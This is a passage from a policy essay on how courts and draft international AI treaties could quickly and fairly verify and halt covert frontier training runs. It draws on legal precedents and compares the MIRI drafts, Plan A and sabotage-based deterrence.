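A judge can issue a restraining order before the other side knows about the lawsuit if sworn evidence shows immediate and irreparable harm. The people it binds can ask the judge to lift it on two days' notice. In the warehouse case, the judge could freeze the situation without warning the tenants and before fully understanding the facts.

In the Pentagon Papers case, the government asked a court on June 15, 1971, to stop *The New York Times* from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The judge issued a temporary order that day. By June 30, two trial courts, two appeals courts and the Supreme Court had ruled on the dispute, with the justices deciding for the newspapers by six votes to three. But the temporary order bound only the *Times*, and on June 18 *The Washington Post* began publishing from its own copy. Similarly, a court order freezing one warehouse would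 not stop a model that someone had already copied to another.

President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills on April 8, 1952, to prevent a strike during the Korean War. A trial judge ruled against him on April 29, but an appeals court let him keep the mills until the Supreme Court ruled. On June 2, the Supreme Court held that he had no legal authority to take them, and he gave them back the same day.

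If a shutdown had to wait for a final ruling, 15 days would take up 5 per cent of a 292-day training run, or 47 per cent of a 32-day one. A wait of 55 days would take up 19 per cent of the longer run and would outlast the shorter one by more than three weeks. An enforcer could act sooner if a judge can issue a temporary order on the first day. The disputes that took 15 and 55 days were famous ones that the courts rushed through, and an ordinary federal lawsuit often takes years, so a law would need to give AI cases the same priority.

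### What a quick hearing misses

The surveillance court works quickly and almost always agrees with the government. It received roughly 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012 and rejected 11. This may mean that judges approve anything, or that officials bring only strong cases. The rejection count also leaves out changes that the judges prompted. In three months of 2013, according to the court's presiding judge, about 24 per cent of applications changed substantially after the court raised questions. In 2017, under a fuller method of counting, the court changed or at least partly refused 467 of 1,614 applications, or 29 per cent.

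The Carter Page case is better evidence of what the judges miss. Page had advised Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, and the FBI suspected him of working with Russian intelligence. The court approved surveillance of him in October 2016 and renewed it three times. In December 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general reported 17 significant errors and omissions in the four applications. For instance, the FBI had left out that Page had been an approved CIA contact, and an FBI lawyer had altered an email to say he was "not a source". The inspector general found no evidence that political bias had influenced the decision to seek surveillance. The department later conceded that the last two applications had not met the legal standard.

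The judges could hardly have found these errors by reading more carefully, because they heard only from the government and didn't have its files. The inspector general had the files, and he still needed about 20 months and more than 170 interviews to find the errors. In the earlier formula for review length, a judge who depends on the applicant's own account counts as a very slow reviewer, so an extra week would help little.

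The case is also a problem for Holmes's argument, because the FBI already had a checklist. Since 2001, agents had been required to keep a file with a supporting document for every fact in an application. When the inspector general checked 29 other applications, the FBI couldn't find the file for four of them, and the other 25 averaged about 20 apparent errors or unsupported statements. The Justice Department later judged that very few of these mattered. Still, the nurses' routine works because each nurse hears the other read, and the agents had nobody listening to them.

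Judges did better when someone disputed the government's claims. In the Pentagon Papers case, the newspapers' lawyers challenged its claims of danger, partly in closed hearings, and the government had to prove its case to keep the ban on publication. Justice Harlan, dissenting, complained that the Court had been "almost irresponsibly feverish". But in 1989 Erwin Griswold, who had argued the government's case, wrote that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from the publication.

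The steel case was also easier because the justices only had to decide whether any law allowed the seizure, not predict whether a strike would leave soldiers in Korea short of ammunition. Posner and Vermeule's point about expertise is much weaker for questions like this. A judge may not be able to tell how dangerous a model is, but can check whether the law sets a limit on undeclared chips, whether inspectors counted more than the limit, and whether the right official signed the order. If the legislature writes the law around such questions, courts can answer them quickly and fairly well.

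The court could test disputed facts by appointing a lawyer with security clearance to speak for the absent tenants and an engineer to examine the meter readings. The lawyer might ask why the technician left his job, which the inspectors may have chosen to leave out. The surveillance court has had a panel of outside advisers since 2015, mostly for new legal questions, but nobody argued against the Page applications.

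### A late check that failed

In February 1942, President Roosevelt signed an order that let the army remove people from parts of the West Coast. The army forced out about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, mostly American citizens, and the government held most of them in camps. Fred Korematsu refused to leave his home in California, and the police arrested him that May. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction by six votes to three on December 18, 1944, the day after the government announced that it would lift the exclusion.

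The justices had plenty of time but still decided the case wrongly, relying on the army's claim of military necessity. Government lawyers knew of reports from naval intelligence, the FBI and the communications regulator that contradicted parts of that claim, but they did not properly disclose them to the Court. A federal judge overturned Korematsu's conviction in 1983, after researchers found the documents. As in the Carter Page case, the reviewers lacked information that the government had.

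The Court did more or less what Posner and Vermeule recommend by accepting the government's word about an emergency. They could still say the decision proves their point, since judges who shared the country's fears added nothing. But the justices might have ruled differently if they had seen the contrary reports in 1942, and requiring the government to disclose evidence that weakens its case would have added very little delay. Ackerman points out that Justice Hugo Black, who wrote the opinion, was a great defender of civil liberties, which suggests that choosing better judges is not enough.

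Ackerman's rising vote requirements might not have helped either. In March 1942, Congress made it a crime to disobey the army's exclusion orders, without a recorded vote against. An 80 per cent requirement protects people only if at least a fifth of legislators are willing to defend them, and it would do little for a small, unpopular company accused of endangering the human race.

The compensation was also inadequate. In 1988, Congress apologised and awarded $20,000 to each surviving detainee, but many detainees had already died. Ackerman calculates that, after allowing for 5 per cent interest, the award amounted to $3.36 for each day of a two-year detention.

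### What a later ruling can repair

A hearing held after a shutdown does not delay the enforcer, but the accused are harmed by any mistake until the court corrects it. How much of that harm a judge can undo depends on what the enforcer did.

A payroll company that loses power for a week can get back its electricity and some money for lost business, though it may not get back its customers. Seized chips are a harder case, because an owner who wins a lawsuit after two years gets back hardware that has lost about half of its four-year useful life for frontier training. If a court can't decide quickly, it should at least make the state compensate the owner for the delay.

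Inspectors also can't forget what they have seen. Under the surveillance law, a court can keep the results of an unlawful wiretap out of a trial, but the agents still know what they heard. If inspectors from a competing country read a company's training code, a judge can forbid them to use it but will struggle to find out whether they did.

Deleting a model is permanent unless somebody keeps a copy. The enforcer could leave an encrypted copy with the court until the case ends, so that an innocent company could recover its work. But someone might steal the copy of a potentially dangerous model, so the court would have to guard it as carefully as the enforcer guards everything else. If the enforcer destroys the building or kills the people inside, the court can only award compensation or punish someone.

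The judge can make an irreversible mistake too. If a court wrongly clears the warehouse and orders the power back on, the tenants may finish their model before an appeal. In the steel case, the appeals court kept the existing situation in place until the Supreme Court had ruled. The same precaution here would keep the machines off for a few more weeks. It should have a strict time limit, because innocent tenants would lose the use of their machines during that time.

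### Inside the country and beyond it

American law already has most of the procedures that a domestic enforcer would need. An on-call judge could freeze the warehouse on the night the technician comes forward. The tenants could have a proper hearing within a week, and the government could wait for a final ruling before it destroyed anything, even if that took 55 days. There would be enough judges for 365 false alarms a year. The surveillance court has 11 judges and handled more than four times that many applications in 2017, although hearings with lawyers on both sides would take longer than those applications did.

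The steel case also shows the risk of acting without a law in place. If a president shut down data centres without clear authority from Congress, the owners could go to court the next morning, and a judge might order the machines back on within three weeks. Legislators can avoid that fight by settling the enforcer's powers beforehand, as Scarry recommends. We can't tell from these cases how judges would handle a hidden technical project whose purpose experts dispute. Truman also handed back the mills when he lost, but officials in other countries may not obey a court.

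The procedures mostly stop working across a border. An American judge can't order the police in Shanghai to cut the power, and international courts depend on states to obey them. In March 1999, Germany asked the International Court of Justice to stop Arizona from executing a German citizen, Walter LaGrand. Within about a day, the court ordered the United States to do what it could to prevent the execution, but Arizona executed him anyway. The court ruled two years later that its order had been binding, and in 2005 the United States withdrew from the agreement that had let Germany bring the case.

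When a strike abroad hits the wrong target, the owner may never get a court hearing on the evidence. In August 1998, American missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. Officials said that a soil sample contained a chemical used to make nerve gas, but outside experts and some American officials doubted the evidence. In 2010, a federal appeals court dismissed the owner's lawsuit because it considered the decision to attack a political question that judges shouldn't review. The owner of a suspected data centre in another country would probably be in the same position, so any independent review of the evidence would have to happen before the strike.

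A court can act as a check without having a veto. Ackerman describes a French rule under which the president must consult the constitutional court before taking emergency powers. The court publishes its opinion, but the president may ignore it. A panel with clearance to see the intelligence could give a similar opinion on a proposed strike within a day or two, and publish it after the strike to avoid warning the target. A president who was sure of the evidence could still go ahead, but would know that the public would eventually read any doubts the panel had.

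## What draft AI agreements provide

Governments could agree in advance to show their evidence to an independent panel before they bomb anything, but neither of two detailed draft treaties requires this. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appeared in September 2025 on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The book argues that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, and the treaty would create an international agency to prevent that. In November, Scher and colleagues reused much of the text for the MIRI agreement described earlier, but put the United States and China in charge. Both texts are illustrations for future negotiators.

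### Deadlines for the suspect, but not for the council

In the September draft, a 15-member Executive Council runs the agency. *Article III* gives five seats to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten to countries elected by region for two-year terms. No member has a veto. In the November draft, the council starts with two members, the United States and China, and can act only if both agree.

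| Step | September draft | November draft | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer another government's concern | The suspect government | The suspect government | 36 hours to acknowledge, 5 days to explain |
| Approve a challenge inspection | 8 of 15 council members | United States and China | None |
| Open the site | The host government | The host government | 24 hours after the council calls for it |
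| Find a violation | Council majority | United States and China | None |
| Change a limit in an emergency | Director-General | Director-General, subject to veto | Lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it |
| Use force | Any single party | Any single party | None |
| Review the use of force | Council majority | United States and China | None |

The suspect has to meet deadlines, but the council can take as long as it likes. The September draft partly limits this by requiring members to vote if they haven't reached consensus after 24 hours. But that rule appears in a passage about changing technical limits, so a government that wanted to delay an inspection could argue that it doesn't apply to inspections. MIRI describes challenge inspections as running on 24-hour timelines, but the 24 hours start only once the council has agreed.

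During those 24 hours, officials may watch the site and search anyone who leaves, which makes it harder to remove the chips. But the United States and China sit on both councils, so either would learn of a request to inspect its territory while the council was still debating it, before officials could start watching the site.

Both drafts also limit challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country. This protects governments from harassment, but at that rate inspectors would need almost seven years to visit the 137 American cryptocurrency mines mentioned earlier. The accuser and the accused must both approve the inspectors. Officials would keep lists of approved inspectors to avoid arguments during a crisis, though a government could still stall by rejecting names beforehand.

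### Force on one government's judgement

Both drafts let a single government act without the council. Under *Article XII*, any party may take "Protective Actions" if it has "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence or is about to start. These actions include hacking, chip seizures and military strikes. Neither draft defines credible evidence or requires anyone else to examine it.

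An unauthorised training run above the limit counts as an attempt at superintelligence, which makes force easier to justify because the accuser only needs credible evidence of the run. This presumption about motives doesn't clearly cover a stockpile of idle chips, so the accuser would also need some sign that the owners meant to use them.

Under the draft terms, a government should first try sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It may skip these steps in an emergency or when time is short, and nobody else has to agree that time is short. A permanent member of the Council that is itself under suspicion can veto the appeal.

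The attacker must then publish a statement at once or "as soon as security permits". The statement must explain the purpose of the action, identify the targets, and promise to stop when specified conditions are met. It doesn't have to include the evidence. The action ends when the agency certifies that the forbidden work has stopped, when the target gives up its chips, or when the attacker decides that the threat is over. These conditions could restrain a blockade or a long hacking campaign, but they hardly matter for a missile strike that has already destroyed its target.

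Other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured action, and the council reviews it afterwards. Scher and colleagues want these powers in writing because they think the threat of force is essential, and because written rules can restrict its misuse. They hope rulings will come fast enough for governments to wait for them before attacking, but no clause sets a deadline for a ruling.

### When the suspect has a veto

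Under the November draft, if the United States suspects a Chinese site, it can demand an explanation within five days, but it then needs China's consent to inspect the site, find a violation or impose a penalty. The draft doesn't require an accused government to recuse itself. The council can't be the neutral arbitrator that MIRI's *Summary* suggests it might be, because its only members are the United States and China.

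Either government can also veto the technical staff's decisions to pause a worrying training run, or to order chips switched off if monitoring can't show what the chips are doing. If the United States bombs a Chinese building on false evidence, the council can't condemn the strike without American consent. Each country can therefore block an investigation of itself and a judgement on its own use of force. An accuser who can't get an inspection can attack, do nothing, or rely on sanctions that may take years.

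The veto matters less at declared data centres, where monitoring is continuous. Any training run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. An American inspector could therefore stop a lawful Chinese run by refusing to sign, but couldn't enter an undeclared building nearby. The September draft is more lenient about lawful training, and lets a developer go ahead if the agency doesn't answer its request within 30 days, unless the agency has asked for more time.

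Scher and colleagues chose a small council because China and the United States lead in AI and fewer members can decide faster. The two governments would probably also insist on a veto before signing. In the September draft, each has only one vote in 15, so eight other countries could order an inspection. China or the United States might still refuse to admit the inspectors, but a refusal after a majority vote would make the suspicion more credible and give other governments a better reason to impose sanctions.

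### Plan A and the threat of sabotage

Plan A has no comparable council. A critic of the AI Futures Project objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would see each other's computing but includes no decision procedures. A defender of the plan concedes that it is "relatively structureless". Apart from public research and the threat to each other's chips, governments would handle problems case by case. The defender thinks this would still be much better than no deal, which may be true, but the plan doesn't specify who declares a violation or how sure they must be before they destroy anything.

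In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect that if a country makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, rival states will sabotage it without holding a vote. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state would spy on the project and then secretly interfere with its training. If that failed, it could openly attack the project's power supply or computers, and eventually bomb the data centre. They want governments to explain these steps to each other in advance and to build data centres away from cities, so that an attack is less likely to start a war.

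This scheme has almost no decision delay, because one government collects the evidence, judges it and acts. It also has no outside check. Each state decides for itself what counts as a bid for dominance, and secret sabotage may never be discovered, so the owner of a lawful data centre might blame faulty equipment.

MIRI distinguishes deterrence by denial, which stops a project from succeeding, from deterrence by punishment, which penalises its owner. Sabotage is mainly denial. Plan A's threat to destroy data centres in Canada and Mongolia is denial if a country uses those data centres to cheat, but only punishment if the forbidden project is hidden elsewhere.

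### Ten thousand chips in a steelworks

In a hypothetical case, satellite pictures show new cooling equipment on the roof of a closed steelworks, and the site's electricity use is consistent with a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents. An unmonitored cluster of this size is plausible, since a member of MIRI's governance team guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. The cluster could pass the drafts' ceiling in three days. Matching a 10^26 FLOP training run that uses today's algorithms would take it 292 days now, or 32 days in two years if algorithms became three times as efficient each year.

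The times in the table run from the accuser's first complaint to a formal decision to stop the project. They are based on each council voting after one day, the host opening the site on time and inspectors needing a day to count the chips.

| Procedure | Who must agree | Shortest time |
|---|---|---|
| September draft, immediate request for an inspection | 8 of 15 council members | 4 days |
| September draft, after waiting for an explanation | 8 of 15 council members | 9 days |
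| November draft, steelworks in another member country | United States and China | 4 days |
| November draft, steelworks in the United States or China | The suspect and the accuser | Blocked while the suspect objects |
| Force by one party under either draft | Nobody else | No required wait |
| Plan A | Not specified | Not specified |
| Sabotage under the deterrence scheme | Nobody else | No required wait |

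Four days is about 1 per cent of the 292-day run and 13 per cent of the 32-day one. Even nine days would be acceptable in most cases, though the cluster would have passed the legal ceiling by then. The missing deadlines matter much more, because if the council took 30 days over each of its two votes, the four-day procedure would last 62 days, almost twice as long as the 32-day run.

Plan A's main threat wouldn't stop this project. The chips in the steelworks would keep running even if the accuser shut down or bombed the suspect's data centres abroad. By the AI Futures Project's own estimates, a project this small would need around two centuries to do one year of open research. Destroying both countries' best computers because of it would make little sense unless the project had stolen a very advanced model.

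A saboteur that already had access to the building's computers might switch the cluster off the same night. Without that access, preparing an attack could take months. If the steelworks turned out to be a cryptocurrency mine, the damage would be done before anyone had checked.

### Disputed evidence

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A's supposedly trustless monitoring still requires a lot of trust. Governments have to trust the original chip declarations, the inspectors, the standards of evidence and whoever settles disputes. Even with better meters, the accuser and the suspect could accept the same electricity readings and still disagree about what they prove and whether a steady load of 10 megawatts justifies a raid.

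He also warns that deliberately vulnerable data centres could make a crisis worse. A government that expects to lose its machines might attack first, and a false alarm could lead to the data centres' rapid destruction. According to Friedman, the AI Futures Project's own analysis gives about a 48 per cent chance that its proposed agreement would fail or become seriously impaired within ten years.

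His point about domestic politics applies to the other drafts too. An American president can't simply order private companies to obey a treaty, because Congress controls legislation and courts hear property claims. If the steelworks were in Ohio, inspectors might need a warrant to enter within 24 hours. Congress would have to pass the necessary law before the treaty took effect. Otherwise, the owner's lawyers could cause the delays that the drafters had tried to prevent.

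Officials may also explain away good evidence. Someone has to decide whether a gap in the chip records is a clerical error or the start of a covert project. A minister who negotiated the agreement, or a regulator who has spent years assuring the public that the system works, has a strong reason to call it a clerical error. OpenAI's staff made a similar misjudgement in June 2026 when they let a suspicious test continue. Voting rules don't solve this problem, because the same officials may be the ones voting.

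### Faster checks and what they still allow

One remedy is a trigger agreed in advance, like the domestic one suggested earlier. For example, if inspectors count more than 16 undeclared H100-equivalents, the electricity is shut off. This makes violations harder for officials to explain away, but it gives control to whoever sets the number. MIRI notes that 16 H100-equivalents is about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. Both drafts let the Director-General change the limit immediately in an emergency, so cutting it to eight could put many laboratories in breach within a day.

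Both drafts allow a reversible freeze, since operators must switch chips off when monitoring can't show what the chips are doing. But neither draft limits how long the chips stay off or offers the owner compensation, so an official could repeatedly freeze a competitor's machines on weak evidence.

Compensation would make this abuse more expensive. At Scher and colleagues' price, 10,000 H100s cost about $310 million. Over a four-year useful life, they lose about $1.5 million in value each week. An international agency could afford to pay that for an occasional mistake, but the owner might lose much more if customers left.

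Governments could also require a vote to block an inspection rather than a vote to permit one, as the chemical weapons treaty does. Under that treaty's three-quarters rule, 12 of the 15 members of the September council would have to object. On a council of two, either government could start an inspection and both would have to object to stop it, so the suspect would lose its veto. If the agreement also had a 16-chip trigger, inspectors could enter the steelworks after one day, count the chips on the next and switch them off before the cluster passed the ceiling. The limit of 20 inspections a year would restrain harassment, but a government could still use those visits to look inside its rival's most secret laboratories.

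Automatic expiry keeps an emergency measure from lasting just because nobody ends it. The Director-General's emergency changes lapse after 30 days, and a freeze could too. But neither draft forbids the Director-General from issuing the same order again on day 31. Expiry can also help a guilty suspect, because if a freeze needed the consent of both the United States and China to continue, either could refuse and restart its machines after a month. Somebody other than the suspect therefore has to decide whether to renew the freeze.

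One possible check is a panel of judges and engineers on call, which neither draft provides. It could follow the same timetable as a domestic court, but governments would have to choose its members before any dispute arose. A country that got friendly judges appointed could use them to make a raid on a competitor look legitimate. Even honest judges would depend on the accuser's evidence, as in the Carter Page case.

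The drafts allow delayed publication, which protects sources and avoids warning the suspect. But "as soon as security permits" sets no deadline, so publication might never happen. The attacker could instead give the panel a sealed file before acting, and the panel could publish it after 90 days with the informants' names removed. Officials could still leave inconvenient facts out of the file, and publication would come too late for anyone killed in a mistaken strike.

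None of these measures can switch off machines in a nuclear-armed state that refuses to let inspectors in. Other governments would still have to decide whether to use force.

### Making a breakout slower

Governments could also keep the council's slow procedures and make a breakout take longer. The most drastic way is to decommission the chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues' estimate of a decade or more applies to a country that has to rebuild the whole industry. It doesn't apply to the steelworks, because the chips there were never counted and so wouldn't be decommissioned.

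The estimate also holds only if algorithms do not improve. If they improved threefold each year, a model that needed 59,000 chips at the start would need only one after ten years, for a training run of the same length. A country could then break out after rebuilding a tiny part of the old industry.

Replacing 20 million decommissioned H100-equivalents would cost about $625 billion at 2025 prices, and the American Constitution requires the government to compensate owners whose property it takes. People would lose AI services that Scher and colleagues consider safe. Closing the chip factories would also disrupt the supply of smartphone chips, which are made with some of the same production processes. Countries would have less reason to join the agreement, because the drafts offer members supervised access to AI hardware.

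Scrapping only some of the chips would gain less time. Under the fivefold rule used earlier, removing nine tenths of them would lengthen a two-month open breakout to ten months, enough for a council that needs several weeks. Governments could reach a similar result more cheaply by limiting production and letting old chips wear out, and the November draft allows the council to cap annual production for this reason. However, a gradual reduction would give little protection in its first years. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks that heavy restrictions on the supply of computing could add 15 to 30 years in many scenarios, even if research on algorithms continued, but this is an opinion rather than a model result.

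Inspectors could also make the remaining chips harder to misuse by allowing only slow cables between them. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so a government that wanted to break out would first have to rewire its data centres, and inspectors might notice. New training methods that need less communication between chips would weaken this protection, which is one reason the drafts restrict research on them.

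Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they left out of their draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips, or make chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. Licences would reverse the usual problem with a veto, because a suspect would need other governments' consent to keep its chips running. But a government could also threaten another country's hospitals and businesses during a trade dispute by refusing to renew their licences. Scher and colleagues expect secure chip controls to take two to five more years to develop, and the controls would not affect chips hidden beforehand.

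Both drafts try to slow an open breakout by requiring 12 months' notice from any country that wants to leave. During that year, the country must give up its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them unusable. These rules would help if a government left for reasons other than building superintelligence. A government that leaves to build it has no reason to obey, so other countries would need to notice quickly if it stopped cooperating.

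Slower research would also delay a hidden project, which most of the hardware measures wouldn't. Limits on chips can't slow research by themselves. MIRI cites early research that found developers made about two thirds of recent algorithmic innovations with less computing power than 16 H100s provide. But a member of MIRI's team guesses that if the 500 most important researchers stopped working on frontier AI, algorithms would improve at about a third of their current pace, which is close to the slower rate considered earlier.

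Monitoring 500 people is much easier than searching every warehouse, but it gives officials power over where those people work and what they may publish. The drafts propose interviews, employment checks and auditors inside companies. An official could use these powers to silence a critic or help a favoured firm, especially if the forbidden subjects were vaguely defined. MIRI acknowledges that it doesn't yet have a specific, workable definition of the research it wants to restrict.
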